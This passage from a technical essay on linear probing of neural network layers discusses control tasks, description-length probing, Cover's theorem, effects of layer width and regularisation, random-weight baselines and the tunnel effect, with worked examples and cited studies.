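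Measures that don't use labels can also miss boundaries that a linear probe finds. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* divided ImageNet photographs into two classes, animals and objects. In ResNet152, linear probe accuracy rose almost steadily with depth and levelled off around layer 124. Clusters that matched the two classes only began to appear around that layer. The thesis explains that a linear probe can use the labels to divide evenly spread data, while clustering finds separate groups only if there are sparse regions between them. For instance, if the data fill a square evenly and the two classes are its left and right halves, a linear probe separates the classes perfectly, but clustering finds a single group.

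### Weak probes or strong ones

Researchers disagree about which probe to trust when different probes give different answers, a debate that has taken place mainly in work on language models. Some prefer simple probes, so that a good score can be attributed to the representation rather than to the probe. Others prefer the strongest probe available, so that it misses as little information as possible.

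Alain and Bengio chose linear probes partly because the last layer of a classifier is itself linear, so a probe measures how well an earlier layer's features would serve as input to a layer of that kind. They also warned that very large models can fit random labels, and that a probe able to do so would give meaningless measurements.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) designed a test for this concern in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags a word has, using the list of numbers that ELMo, a language model, produces for each word in a sentence. For a control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising each word's tag. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control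 task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and more than 21 points on the random one, so its small advantage on the real task may come from its ability to memorise. This evidence fits Hewitt and Liang's comparison of probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials, better than Alain and Bengio's comparison of probes to thermometers.

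A linear part-of-speech probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4) than on the first (26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe can more easily identify the word itself from the first layer and use that as a shortcut to the part of speech.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the distinction between a representation that encodes the label and a probe that learns the task. They treat probing as an attempt to estimate Shannon information. Any probe's cross-entropy gives a lower bound on that information,

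I(T;Y) ≥ H(Y) − (cross-entropy of the probe),

and the bound is tightest for the best probe. On this view, an experimenter who deliberately uses a weak probe only makes the estimate worse. They also object that the random-tag task is unlike natural language, since a lookup table is the ideal solution, and that selectivity punishes memorisation even though people learn words partly by memorising them.

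A perfect probe would reveal almost nothing about the layers, which is a problem for their position. Pimentel and colleagues prove that BERT's representations contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence does, as long as no two sentences get the same representation. Similarly, the data processing inequality implies that a perfect probe's information curve for the example network could never rise, and it would be nearly flat if the network classifies well.

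Pimentel and colleagues accept this consequence. They reply that researchers who prefer simple probes actually care about how easy the information is to extract, and that the field needs a proper definition of ease. They knew of no attempt to define it, except possibly Xu and colleagues' concept of usable information.

Their own experiment also shows that even a strong probe is imperfect. For each estimate, they trained 50 neural networks and kept the best. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same representation in every sentence. In theory, BERT's representation should contain at least as much information about the part of speech as fastText's. But the estimate for BERT was higher in only five of eleven languages, and in Turkish it was 0.13 bits lower. So even with the strongest available probe, the result still depends on the probe and the amount of data.

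The objection to simple probes is instead that the choice of family is arbitrary. A linear probe can fail on a layer that determines the label completely. The best reply is that its score measures usable information for a stated family rather than the total. Alain and Bengio's reason for choosing the linear family is strongest at the late layer of the example network, because the network's own output is a logistic function of a weighted sum of that layer. That reason is weaker at the early layer, where the network still applies two more rounds of weighted sums and ReLUs before the output.

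Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, argue that the two sides disagree less than they seem to. They defend Hewitt and Liang's distinction on information-theoretic grounds. They also compare control tasks with Pimentel and colleagues' method, which removes a word's context and measures how much information is lost. The errors of the two methods differ only by terms that don't affect the choice of probe, and in their experiments both methods mostly favoured the same probes.

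### Control tasks for pictures

A weakness of control tasks for comparing layers is that selectivity depends on the layer as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that probes a language model through a prompt, and the method reached 74.48% on a random-tag task. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the paper had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. In Hewitt and Liang's task, the word determines the random tag, so the control task is easier at a layer from which the word is easy to identify.

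The right control task for the example network isn't obvious, because each photograph, unlike a word, usually appears only once. If an experimenter gives every photograph its own random label, no probe can predict the labels of new photographs. Every probe then scores about 50% on the test set, and selectivity is just ordinary accuracy minus 50 points. A useful control needs to base the random labels on something that recurs across photographs, such as the individual animal or the place.

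In the polar bear pictures that Nolting and colleagues studied, two of the zoos had only female bears, so a probe could predict sex from the enclosure. When the team tested the probe on a zoo left out of training, the AUROC was 1.0, but the test set contained only two bears.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) dealt with a similar problem in language models. Its probes predicted whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Success was more common at earlier positions, so a probe could do well just by identifying the position. One control shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other. An experimenter with pictures from several zoos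 could likewise shuffle the labels within each zoo.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes the property in question, but the polar bear example suggests more caution. If the control gave every bear a random label and the test used new bears, any probe would score close to chance on the control task. A probe that recognised only the enclosure could then be highly selective without using any information about the bear.

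### Counting the data a probe needs

Description-length probing measures more directly how easily a label can be extracted. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that Alice and Bob both have the representations of a set of pictures, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. A good probe reduces the number of bits she needs, because a label with predicted probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the total number of bits must account for the probe as well.

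The online code handles this by sending the labels in blocks. Alice sends the first block without a probe, at 1 bit per yes-or-no label. She and Bob then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the labels. The description length is the total number of bits sent.

Suppose an experimenter does this for two layers of the example network with 2,000 pictures and gets these hypothetical results:

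| Pictures used to train the probe | New labels sent | Early layer, bits per label | Late layer, bits per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 125 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 125 | 125 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 250 | 250 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| **Total bits** | **2,000** | **575** | **350** |

With 1,000 training pictures, the probes have the same cross-entropy, so a curve of cross-entropy across layers would be flat. The description lengths differ by 225 bits because the probe on the late layer needed far fewer pictures to learn. If Alice sent another 20,000 labels at 0.10 bits each, both totals would grow by 2,000 bits. The difference would stay at 225 bits, but the ratio between the totals would fall from 1.64 to 1.10. Experimenters should therefore use the same number of pictures for every layer and report that number.

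Voita and Titov also used a variational code, which counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights as well as the bits needed to encode the labels. It can describe less important weights less precisely and remove hidden units, so a simple rule takes fewer bits than a complicated one.

They tested both codes on Hewitt and Liang's tasks. At ELMo's lowest layer, the standard probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). This happened in eight of ten probe settings. But the random tags always had the longer description. With the default probe, the online code took 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. The variational probe also kept more hidden units for the random tags, with 214 and 137 in its two hidden layers compared with 33 and 49 for the real tags.

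Description length distinguished ELMo's upper two layers when accuracy could not. Probes on these layers scored 97.5% and 97.3% accuracy, and a different random start could reverse their order. Their description lengths under the online code were 96 and 115 kilobits, and these values were stable across random starts.

One objection to description length is that it still depends on the experimenter's choices, such as the kind of probe, the training method and the size of the blocks. Voita and Titov reply that the results changed little across their ten probe settings and that the two codes, online and variational, agreed. But the codes disagreed in a comparison on their only two-class task, which was to decide whether two phrases refer to the same thing. The comparison was between ELMo's second layer and the same layer in a version of the model with random weights above the lowest layer. The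 online code was shorter for the trained layer (55 kilobits against 65), while the variational code was slightly shorter for the random one (54.3 kilobits against 56.8).

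## How layer width, sample size and pooling distort the comparison

The example network's early probe has 2,049 parameters and its late probe has 33, but both train on the same 2,000 images. This difference in size alone can make a layer curve rise, even if the best possible linear probe does equally well at every layer.

### How many labellings a flat boundary can fit

Suppose the experimenter ignores the real labels and gives each training picture a 0 or a 1 by tossing a coin. A probe that fits these labels perfectly has learned nothing about lions. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, set out a theorem that gives the chance that a perfect fit exists. For n pictures with d values each, the share of all 2ⁿ labellings that a flat boundary can fit is

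2¹⁻ⁿ × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d)],

where C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n−1. This is also the probability of at most d heads in n−1 tosses of a fair coin. If n is at most d + 1, the share is 100%. If n is 2(d + 1), it is exactly half.

Orhan (2014) gives a short proof in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*. It adds one point to a set of n points and counts the new labellings that come from each old labelling a boundary can fit. If one of the fitting boundaries passes through the new point, a slight shift puts that point on either side, so the old labelling yields two new ones. Otherwise it yields one. Forcing a boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so the count for n + 1 points in d dimensions is the count for n points in d dimensions plus the count for n points in d − 1. Repeating this step produces the sum.

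For three points on a line, the formula gives 6 linearly separable labellings out of 8. In the other two, the middle point has a different label from both of its neighbours, and the three-point example uses one of these.

| Layer | Values | Share of random labellings that a flat boundary can fit, with 2,000 pictures | Number of pictures at which the share is half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2,048 | 100% | 4,098 |
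| Middle | 1,024 | 87% | 2,050 |
| Late | 32 | less than 1 in 10⁵⁰⁰ | 66 |

The figure for the middle layer is the chance of getting at most 1,024 heads in 1,999 fair coin tosses. The average is 999.5 heads and the standard deviation is 22.4, so the limit is about 1.12 standard deviations above the average, and Φ(1.12) = 0.87. The share changes quickly with the number of pictures, and would be 99.97% with 1,900 and 0.07% with 2,200.

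### When the points are not in general position

The theorem assumes that the points are in general position. For a probe with a constant term, this means that no three points lie on one line, no four on one plane, and so on up to the dimension of the space. Points drawn from a Gaussian distribution that varies in every direction meet this condition with probability 1. Hidden-layer activations may not meet it, and alignments among them reduce the number of labellings the probe can fit.

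ReLU zeros are one cause. If a filter's response is negative everywhere on every picture, the ReLU turns its whole map into zeros, which can't help any probe. If four of the eight filters in the first convolution were dead like this, the early layer would have at most 1,024 useful values, and the share would fall from 100% to 87% or less. Two pictures can also have identical values. For example, if all 32 late values are zero for both a lion picture and an empty one, no probe of any kind can separate them.

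Zeros do less harm when they fall in different places on different pictures, and a ReLU can even remove an alignment. Before its ReLU and pooling, the first convolution outputs 8,192 values, but all of them are weighted sums of the same 1,024 pixels (plus constants). The pictures therefore vary in at most 1,024 directions, and a flat boundary can fit at most 87% of random labellings until the ReLU removes this restriction.

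An experimenter can check whether a flat boundary could fit every labelling of the 2,000 pictures at the early layer by adding a column of ones to the table of stored values and computing its rank, which is the size of the largest set of rows in which none is a linear combination of the others. Every labelling can be fitted if the rank is 2,000, and at least one cannot if the rank is lower.

### What training accuracy and held-out accuracy show

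If the early layer passes the rank check, 100% training accuracy there is no evidence that the layer contains information about the label, because the probe could have fitted any labels. The same score at the late layer would be strong evidence that the representation is organised by class, because a probe there could almost never fit random labels perfectly.

Larger networks have the same problem. The nearly perfect training accuracy of Belcher's linear probes means little at the early layers. Some of these layers had about a million values, far more than the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10. Even the last convolutional representation had 25,088 values. A flat boundary in that many dimensions could fit 79% of random two-class labellings of 50,000 pictures in general position.

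In the language-model experiments of *RAPTOR*, 152 of the 168 combinations of layer and dataset (90.5%) were linearly separable. The count came from linear SVMs with very weak penalties. Some runs gave warnings that they had not converged, so a few of the other 16 combinations may be separable too. For the Common dataset, the training data were separable at 24 of 28 layers, yet even carefully tuned probes averaged only 69% to 74% accuracy across layers on new sentences, depending on the model.

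A boundary that fits the training points perfectly may still not settle which class a new picture belongs to. Cover called a new point ambiguous if some boundaries that fit the training points put it in one class and some put it in the other. For random labels that a boundary can fit, his formula gives a new picture a 100% chance of being ambiguous at the early layer, 99% at the middle layer and 1.6% at the late layer. Real labels make new pictures easier to classify than these figures suggest, because pictures of the same class tend to cluster and training tends to place the boundary between the clusters. Cover deliberately left out both effects.

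Held-out accuracy, the score on pictures the probe didn't train on, is therefore the score to compare across layers. But it depends on both how good the best boundary is and how close the probe came to finding it with 2,000 pictures. Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition*, separated these two errors in 169 image models that had learned without labels. They estimated the first mainly from the probe's training error and the second from the additional error on new pictures. That is reasonable on ImageNet, where more than a million training pictures far outnumber the values in a representation. But at the early layer of the example network, the estimate of the first error would always be zero.

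Across the 169 models, longer representations had less of the first error and more of the second. The difference came from the effective number of dimensions, meaning the number of directions in which the representations varied. So a wide layer with many dead or duplicated values may overfit less than its length suggests.

### Penalties, scaling and early stopping

The usual remedy for overfitting is a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, but the same penalty affects wide and narrow layers differently. Suppose m values in a layer are all +1 on lion pictures and −1 on the rest. The probe can give lион pictures a score of s by setting each weight to s/m, which makes the sum of the squared weights s²/m. The penalty for the same score is therefore 64 times smaller with 2,048 such values than with 32. A penalty strong enough to stop the probe on a wide early layer from memorising its pictures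 may be too strong for the probe on a narrow late layer.

The scale of a layer's values also matters, since making them ten times larger makes the penalty for the same scores 100 times smaller. Standardising removes this difference, but after a ReLU it can greatly enlarge values that are rarely active. Suppose a value is 1 on two of the 2,000 training pictures and 0 on all the others. Its standard deviation is about 0.03, so after standardising it is about 32 on those two pictures. The probe can then memorise both with a very small weight. If a layer has thousands of rarely active values, the probe can memorise many pictures this way.

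Early stopping, which ends training before the probe fully fits its data, also acts like a penalty. Alain and Bengio used 10,000 validation images to decide when to stop training their probes on handwritten digits. Belcher stopped training each probe once its validation accuracy had not improved for five passes through the data.

Plain gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which the pictures vary most, and the largest variance limits the step size. If every pair of standardised values in a layer has a correlation of 0.1, the largest variance is about 206 at the early layer and 4 at the late one, while the variance in every other direction is 0.9 at both. The early probe therefore needs about 50 times as many steps as the late one to learn from those other directions. If both probes stop after the same number of steps, the early one may score lower only because it is further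 from convergence. Stopping early also makes the result depend on the starting weights and the step size, which weakens the guarantee that comes with a convex loss.

For these reasons, the experimenter should tune each layer's probe separately on validation pictures, which belong to neither the training set nor the test set. *RAPTOR* describes one such procedure:

1. Standardise the values using means and standard deviations from the training set only.
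2. Fit the probe with each of 100 penalty strengths.
3. Keep the strength with the best validation accuracy.
4. Refit the probe on the training and validation sets together, then test it.

Across six language models and six datasets, this raised accuracy by an average of 3.52 points over probes with a fixed penalty. In one Llama model, the gain was 7.4 points on a hate-speech dataset but only 0.7 points on statements about cities. If the gain varies as much between layers, a fixed penalty could change the shape of a layer curve as well as its height.

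How the experimenter divides the data can matter as much as the tuning. On a dataset of factual statements, the tuned linear probe beat a more elaborate nonlinear method by 1.94 points at the best layer. When all statements about the same subject were kept in the same part of the data, the advantage fell to 0.01 points. For animal pictures, the equivalent precaution is to keep all pictures of one animal in the same part.

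### Learning curves

Even a well-tuned probe on a wide layer needs more pictures than one on a narrow layer. Suppose that at every layer the class means lie two standard deviations from the midpoint between them, and that the noise is equal and independent in all d directions. The best possible probe then gets Φ(2) = 97.7% at every layer. A difference-of-means probe fitted to n pictures gets approximately

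Φ(4/√(4 + d/n)).

| Training pictures | Early (2,048 values) | Middle (1,024 values) | Late (32 values) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 79.1% | 85.5% | 97.3% |
| 500 | 92.0% | 94.8% | 97.6% |
| 2,000 | 96.3% | 97.0% | 97.7% |
| 20,000 | 97.6% | 97.7% | 97.7% |

With 100 pictures, the layer curve climbs by 18 points, although the three layers have the same usable label information. With 20,000 pictures, it is practically flat. The formula depends on the number of pictures only through the ratio d/n. *RAPTOR* tested a similar prediction on real language-model representations by varying the number of examples while keeping the layer fixed. Accuracy mostly followed the trend that the theory predicted from this ratio.

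Each column of the table is a learning curve, which shows how a probe's score changes with the number of pictures used to train it. An experimenter can draw one for each layer by training probes on, say, 125, 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 pictures, tuning the penalty again at each size and always using the same test pictures. If the gap between two layers shrinks as the number of pictures grows, at least part of it arose because the probes had too few pictures to learn from. If the curves level off at different scores, the lower-scoring layer probably lacks information that this kind of probe could use.

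Two learning curves can also cross, so which layer is better depends on the number of pictures. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) constructs an extreme case. One representation is a copy of the label with some errors, for example 5%. The other is a list of d zeros and ones, and the label depends on whether a fixed but unknown selection of them contains an odd number of ones. A probe on the first is right 95% of the time from the start and never improves. A probe on the second that can solve for the selection is perfect soon after it has seen more than d examples, but until then it does worse than the first. Its curve could look flat at 50% for a long time, so a flat stretch doesn't prove that information is missing.

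Crossings also happen with real images. Dubois and colleagues compared two image models on ImageNet's thousand classes. With all the training labels, probe accuracy was 76% on the first model and 74% on the second. With three labelled images per class, it was 37% on the first and 63% on the second.

Whitney and colleagues propose fixing a target loss in advance and measuring how many examples a probe needs to reach it. A second measure adds up the probe's loss above the target as the number of training examples grows. In the hypothetical description-length table for the early and late layers, a probe with a target of 0.2 bits per label would need 125 training pictures at the late layer and between 500 and 1,000 at the early one. The excess loss would total 100 bits at the late layer and 275 at the early one. Unlike a ratio of description lengths, these figures would not change if the experimenter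 collected another 20,000 pictures, as long as both probes stayed below the target.

### Giving every layer the same width

Another approach is to reduce the number of features from the wide layers before fitting the probes. This also saves memory, since a single probe on one of the first layers of Inception v3 can take up several gigabytes, more than the network itself.

Alain and Bengio kept 1,000 randomly chosen values from each layer of that network, using the same selection for every picture. The layers had between 4,000 and 426,320 values, so each probe used between about 0.2% and 25% of its layer. They acknowledged that this gave some layers an unfair advantage and that they had found no simple fair solution. In their defence, 13 of the 17 probed layers had more than 100,000 values.

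In the example network, cutting every layer to 32 randomly chosen values would keep 1.6% of the early layer, 3.1% of the middle layer and all of the late one. This would usually remove information held in one small part of the picture, but keep information repeated across many values. The probes would all overfit by the same small amount, but the curve would be biased towards rising with depth because the earlier layers had lost more information. Repeating the test with several random selections would show how much the early layer's score depends on which values are kept.

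Principal component analysis keeps the directions in which the pictures vary most. It uses every value, so it loses less than a random selection when the values are highly correlated. But it ignores the labels, so it can discard a class difference that lies in a direction with little variance, as in the correlated-noise example. Keeping 32 components at each layer would also treat the layers unequally, since it would discard nothing at the late layer. Storage can also be a problem, because reducing the early layer to 32 components takes 65,536 weights, while the probe that follows has only 33 adjustable numbers.

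Spatial pooling replaces each map of a convolutional layer with a single number, usually its average, which removes all information about where in the map a feature occurred. The layers of the example network would still differ in width after pooling. The early layer would shrink to 8 values and become the narrowest, the middle layer would shrink to 16, and the late layer would stay at 32. Because an average is a weighted sum, the best possible linear probe on the averages can't beat the best possible one on the full maps. With few training pictures, however, a probe fitted to the averages may beat one fitted to the full maps.

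For some tasks, pooling does not limit what a linear probe can do. In *Capacity of Group-invariant Linear Readouts from Equivariant Representations*, Farrell, Bordelon and colleagues (2021) considered probes that must give the same answer for a picture and all its shifted copies. They proved that, in a convolutional layer whose edges wrap around, a linear probe can fit a set of such labels if and only if a linear probe on the map averages can. Each map then counts as one dimension in Cover's formula, however many values it contains. A layer with eight 16×16 maps would count as 8 dimensions instead of 2,048, and a probe with a constant term could fit only half of all possible labellings of 18 pictures, where shifted copies share the original's label. The example network pads its edges with zeros and uses max pooling, so the result applies to it only roughly.

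In the VGG networks, Belcher tested pooling by summing the values in each feature map, which reduced 25,088 values to 512 at the end of the convolutional part. (Belcher's thesis lists about 250,000 weights for a ten-class linear probe on these 512 sums, but that is the number for the unpooled values, and the pooled probe has about 5,000.) On CIFAR-10, pooling lowered test accuracy there by 5 to 10 points, and by more at earlier layers. Accuracy plotted against depth would therefore have risen more steeply with pooled probes than with full probes on the same network. On Tiny ImageNet, pooling made almost no difference at any depth.

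Belcher concluded that most of the useful information was in which features were present rather than in their exact positions. But the Tiny ImageNet result could also reflect reduced overfitting, since pooling brought training accuracy much closer to test accuracy. The pooled probes may have lost useful information about position but gained about as much accuracy from having fewer weights to fit. Learning curves for both kinds of probe could help separate the two effects. If the full probes became more accurate than the pooled ones as the number of training pictures grew, that would mean position mattered.

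## When every layer scores the same

Even when every probe is tuned separately, the early, middle and late layers of the example network might all score about 98%. At least five explanations fit this flat curve, and each predicts the result of a further test.

| Explanation | Test | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| The pixels already separate the classes | Fit the same probe to the pixels | About 98% |
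| Almost any weights would do | Fit the same probes to the network with random weights | About 98% |
| The scores are near a ceiling | Compare losses or margins, or use harder pictures | Differences appear |
| The test set is too small | Use more pictures and compare the layers picture by picture | Differences appear |
| The layers are alike for this probe | All of the above | No difference above a limit set in advance |

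Several of these can be true at once. For example, if the pixels already separate the classes, probe accuracy will probably be near its ceiling across the layers too.

### Starting from the pixels

The pixel baseline is the score of a linear probe fitted to the picture itself, which for the example network means 1,024 brightness values. *Conditional Predictive Sufficient Statistics for Visual Representation Learning* (2026) shows why a layer curve needs this baseline. Its network learned without labels. On images of handwritten digits, 0 to 9, the probes' accuracy peaked at 87.3% in the second block and fell to 77.2% at the output, but a linear classifier on the pixels got 91.6%, more than any layer. Without that figure, the peak could be mistaken for an improvement over the pixels. On CIFAR-10, the best layer got 32.2% and the pixels 32.1%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the network,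 because each probe read only the last of the positions into which the network divides a picture.

The accuracy of a pixel baseline also depends on how it is fitted. Zarka and colleagues' linear classifier on CIFAR-10 pixels reached 39.5% accuracy, about seven points higher than another pixel baseline. Experimenters should therefore fit their own baseline, using the same images and tuning as for the probes.

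How well two classes separate in raw pixels depends on the pair. Waagen, Rainey and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Inter-Layer Functional Mappings of Deep Learning Models*, scored every pair of classes by joining all the pictures of both into a tree with the shortest possible total length. They divided the number of links between pictures of different classes by 1,000, the number of pictures per class, and subtracted the result from 1. A score near 0 means the classes are thoroughly mixed, and a score near 1 means they are well separated. In raw pixels, every pair of digits scored between 0.9 and 1, with 4 and 9 the lowest. Pairs from CIFAR-10 ranged from about 0.05 to 0.8, with cats and dogs among the hardest to separate and ships and frogs the easiest.

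The layers of a network that tells zeros from ones can therefore add little to the separation already present in the pixels. The tree score can't replace a linear probe, though. In the three-point example, only two links would join the classes, one on each side of class 0, so the score would be 0.998 even though a flat boundary reaches only 75% accuracy.

### What random weights can do

In Alain and Bengio's small digit network, random weights alone removed three quarters of the probes' mistakes, and the first ReLU helped most.

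The three-point example shows how a ReLU layer with random weights can help. Suppose a layer multiplies x by eight random weights, each equally likely to be positive or negative, and applies a ReLU to each product. As long as both signs occur, a flat boundary can separate the classes, just as it could after the ReLUs of x and −x. The chance that all eight weights have the same sign is 1 in 128, so an untrained layer makes the classes separable by a flat boundary more than 99% of the time.

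*The Separation Capacity of Random Neural Networks* (Dirksen, Genzel and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version. If every picture of one class is at least some distance δ from every picture of the other, two random ReLU layers make the classes linearly separable with high probability, provided the layers are wide enough. For a finite set of pictures, the required width of the first layer grows only with the logarithm of the number of pictures, but it also grows at least as fast as 1/δ⁸, so halving δ multiplies the required width by at least 256. The requirement for the second layer is even stricter, although Dirksen and colleagues expect it can be relaxed.

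The theorem doesn't predict a score for the example network because it assumes different random constants from those in a standard initialization and covers dense layers rather than small filters. It also holds for any labelling of a finite set of pictures, even one assigned by coin toss, so it does more to explain how a random layer can fit training pictures than how it can classify new ones.

### Subtracting the untrained score

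The obvious next step is to subtract the untrained baseline from the trained score at each layer. Both probes then have the same number of adjustable numbers and the same training pictures, which removes much of the distortion from layer width. Here are some hypothetical results for the example network:

| Layer | Trained | Untrained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 98% | 97% | 1 point |
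| Middle | 98% | 97% | 1 point |
| Late | 98% | 91% | 7 points |

Probe scores are flat across the layers of the trained network, but training made much more difference at the late layer. The trained weights keep the information the probe needs, while random weights lose some of it when they squeeze 1,024 values into 32. The 7-point difference therefore doesn't mean that the late layer improved on the middle one.

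This happened in Waagen and colleagues' results. On each dataset, they trained a network with four convolutional and two dense layers from five random starts, and computed their tree score for all 45 pairs of classes before and after training. To test whether the average score had risen at a layer, they shuffled the "before" and "after" scores 50,000 times and counted how often the shuffled scores showed a rise at least as large.

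On handwritten digits, training did not significantly raise the score at any of the four convolutions in any of the five networks. It raised the score at the first dense layer significantly, but by less than 0.01. On CIFAR-10, where the score on raw pixels left more room for improvement, training raised the scores at the third and fourth convolutions by 0.10 to 0.21. On the digits, the last dense layer gained the most, 0.15 to 0.23, but nearly all of that gain reversed a drop that the layer had caused before training. With its random initial weights, it reduced 512 numbers to 10 and lowered the score by 0.14 to 0.22. After training, it raised the score by only about 0.005 over the layer before it.

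These before-and-after comparisons used training pictures, which is risky. With random labels on CIFAR-10, the score at the last layer still rose by about 1, the largest rise possible for classes that start out mixed. On new pictures, the score didn't consistently improve at any layer.

In *Interpreting Intentionally Flawed Models with Linear Probes*, Graziani, Müller and Andrearczyk (2019) found that linear probes classified held-out images more accurately on trained networks than on random ones, both for digits and for ten classes of photographs. They plot the results but don't give the numbers, so the size of the gain at each layer is unknown.

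A difference of zero is even harder to interpret than a positive one. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) simulated inputs that each depended on two hidden values, then used a linear probe to try to recover those values from the output of a ReLU network. Once the network was about 100 units wide, the probe did as well on networks with random weights as on trained ones. They then predicted the network's output from the two values instead. At a width of 1,024, the values explained 99% of the variance in the output for networks trained with a penalty on large weights, 78% for those trained without it, and about 20% for random ones.

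Their hidden values were continuous, but the reverse prediction also works for a yes-or-no label. The best guess at a representation, given only the label, is the class mean. The label therefore explains a share

Tr(SSb)/(Tr(SSb) + Tr(SSw)) = 1/(1 + C)

of the layer's variance, where C is the ratio of within-class to between-class variation. If C is 9 in the untrained network and 1 in the trained one, the share rises from 10% to 50%, even if both probes score 98%.

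The subtraction doesn't show what training changed either, because a random layer differs from a trained one in many ways. Spiridonov and colleagues therefore also tested random layers with one property copied from the trained weights.

### Why accuracy stops rising first

Accuracy depends only on which side of the boundary each picture falls on. If z = w·h + b, a picture's margin is z when its label is 1 and −z when its label is 0, so a positive margin means a correct answer. If every test picture has a margin of 2, accuracy is 100% and the cross-entropy is 0.18 bits. If every margin doubles to 4, the cross-entropy falls to 0.03 bits, but accuracy stays at 100%. Likewise, the formula Φ(1/√D) levels off near 100% as the separation fuzziness D shrinks.

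Once the classes are separable, the loss partly reflects how strongly the penalty limited the weights, because doubling w and b doubles every margin without moving the boundary. Dividing each margin by the length of w gives the picture's distance from the boundary, which stays the same under that doubling. To compare layers, the experimenter should also divide this distance by the typical spread of the layer's representation, because a layer that multiplies everything by ten makes every distance ten times larger.

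The ceiling can also be below 100%. If 2% of the test pictures were mislabelled, a probe that recognised every lion would score 98%, so a flat curve at 98% might mean that all three layers are perfect. A quick way to check is to look at the pictures that all three probes get wrong. Measuring Shannon label information doesn't avoid the ceiling, because the 0.86-bit floor leaves the layers little room to differ.

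### The tunnel effect

In deeper networks, the flat part of the curve can cover more than half the layers. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained dense networks, VGGs and ResNets on small photographs from 10 or 100 classes and fitted linear probes to their layers. They called the layers where accuracy climbs the "extractor" and the remaining layers the "tunnel". The tunnel starts where a probe first reaches 95% (or, more strictly, 98%) of the network's final accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it started at layer 7 of a 19-layer VGG under both thresholds, and at layer 20 (95%) or layer 29 (98%) of a 34-layer ResNet.

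The tunnel layers still changed the representation. In the VGG, each class contracted around its centre while the centres moved apart. The numerical rank, here the number of directions whose variance is at least a thousandth of the largest, fell to about the number of classes. Resetting the tunnel's weights to their values from before training made the network much worse, so the trained network depended on those layers. But the task doesn't require them, since shorter networks trained from scratch did about as well as the full one, as long as they were no shorter than its extractor.

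In ResNet152, the score of a probe for animals versus objects levelled off before the network had separated the individual ImageNet classes. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* reports that clusters for those classes emerged only around layer 140.

Fewer classes tended to make the tunnel longer. In the ResNet, on a larger dataset with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, the tunnel began at layer 17 with all ten classes and at layer 9 with three. This result is hard to extend to two classes because the definition of the tunnel becomes very lenient. If the network's final accuracy is 98%, a layer counts as part of the tunnel when its probe reaches 95% of that, or 93.1%. A probe at 93.1% makes more than three times as many mistakes as the network. For an easy pair of classes, even a probe on the raw pixels might qualify.

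*What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (Harun, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea with 64 networks and 8,604 probes. It measured tunnels by how much probes for new sets of classes get worse in the later layers, a different symptom that Masarczyk and colleagues also reported. The second-to-last layer kept less than 80% of the best layer's accuracy on such classes in 39 of the networks, and at least 95% in four. Every network trained on CIFAR pictures had a tunnel, but training on more classes, on larger pictures or on randomly cropped and flipped copies weakened the tunnel.

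The two teams disagree about whether the tunnel learns anything specific to its task. Masarczyk and colleagues trained a VGG on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five. Combining the first extractor with the second tunnel barely changed accuracy on the first task (92.5% compared with 92.0%). Harun and colleagues tried this with a ResNet and fifty classes per task, and accuracy fell from 64.0% to 37.6%. The experiments used different networks, images and numbers of classes, so I don't think either result settles the matter for small networks.

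The size of a network's final scores at the start of training also affects how much its later layers compress. *Unpacking Softmax* (2025) reports that networks whose scores started smaller ended with more compressed, lower-rank representations and did worse on unfamiliar data.

The example network has small input images and few classes, like the networks with strong tunnels, but it is shallower, with only three hidden representations. In the dense networks that Masarczyk and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, the tunnel started at the fourth layer regardless of the network's depth. The example network may therefore have no tunnel on a hard pair of classes.

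### Making the task harder

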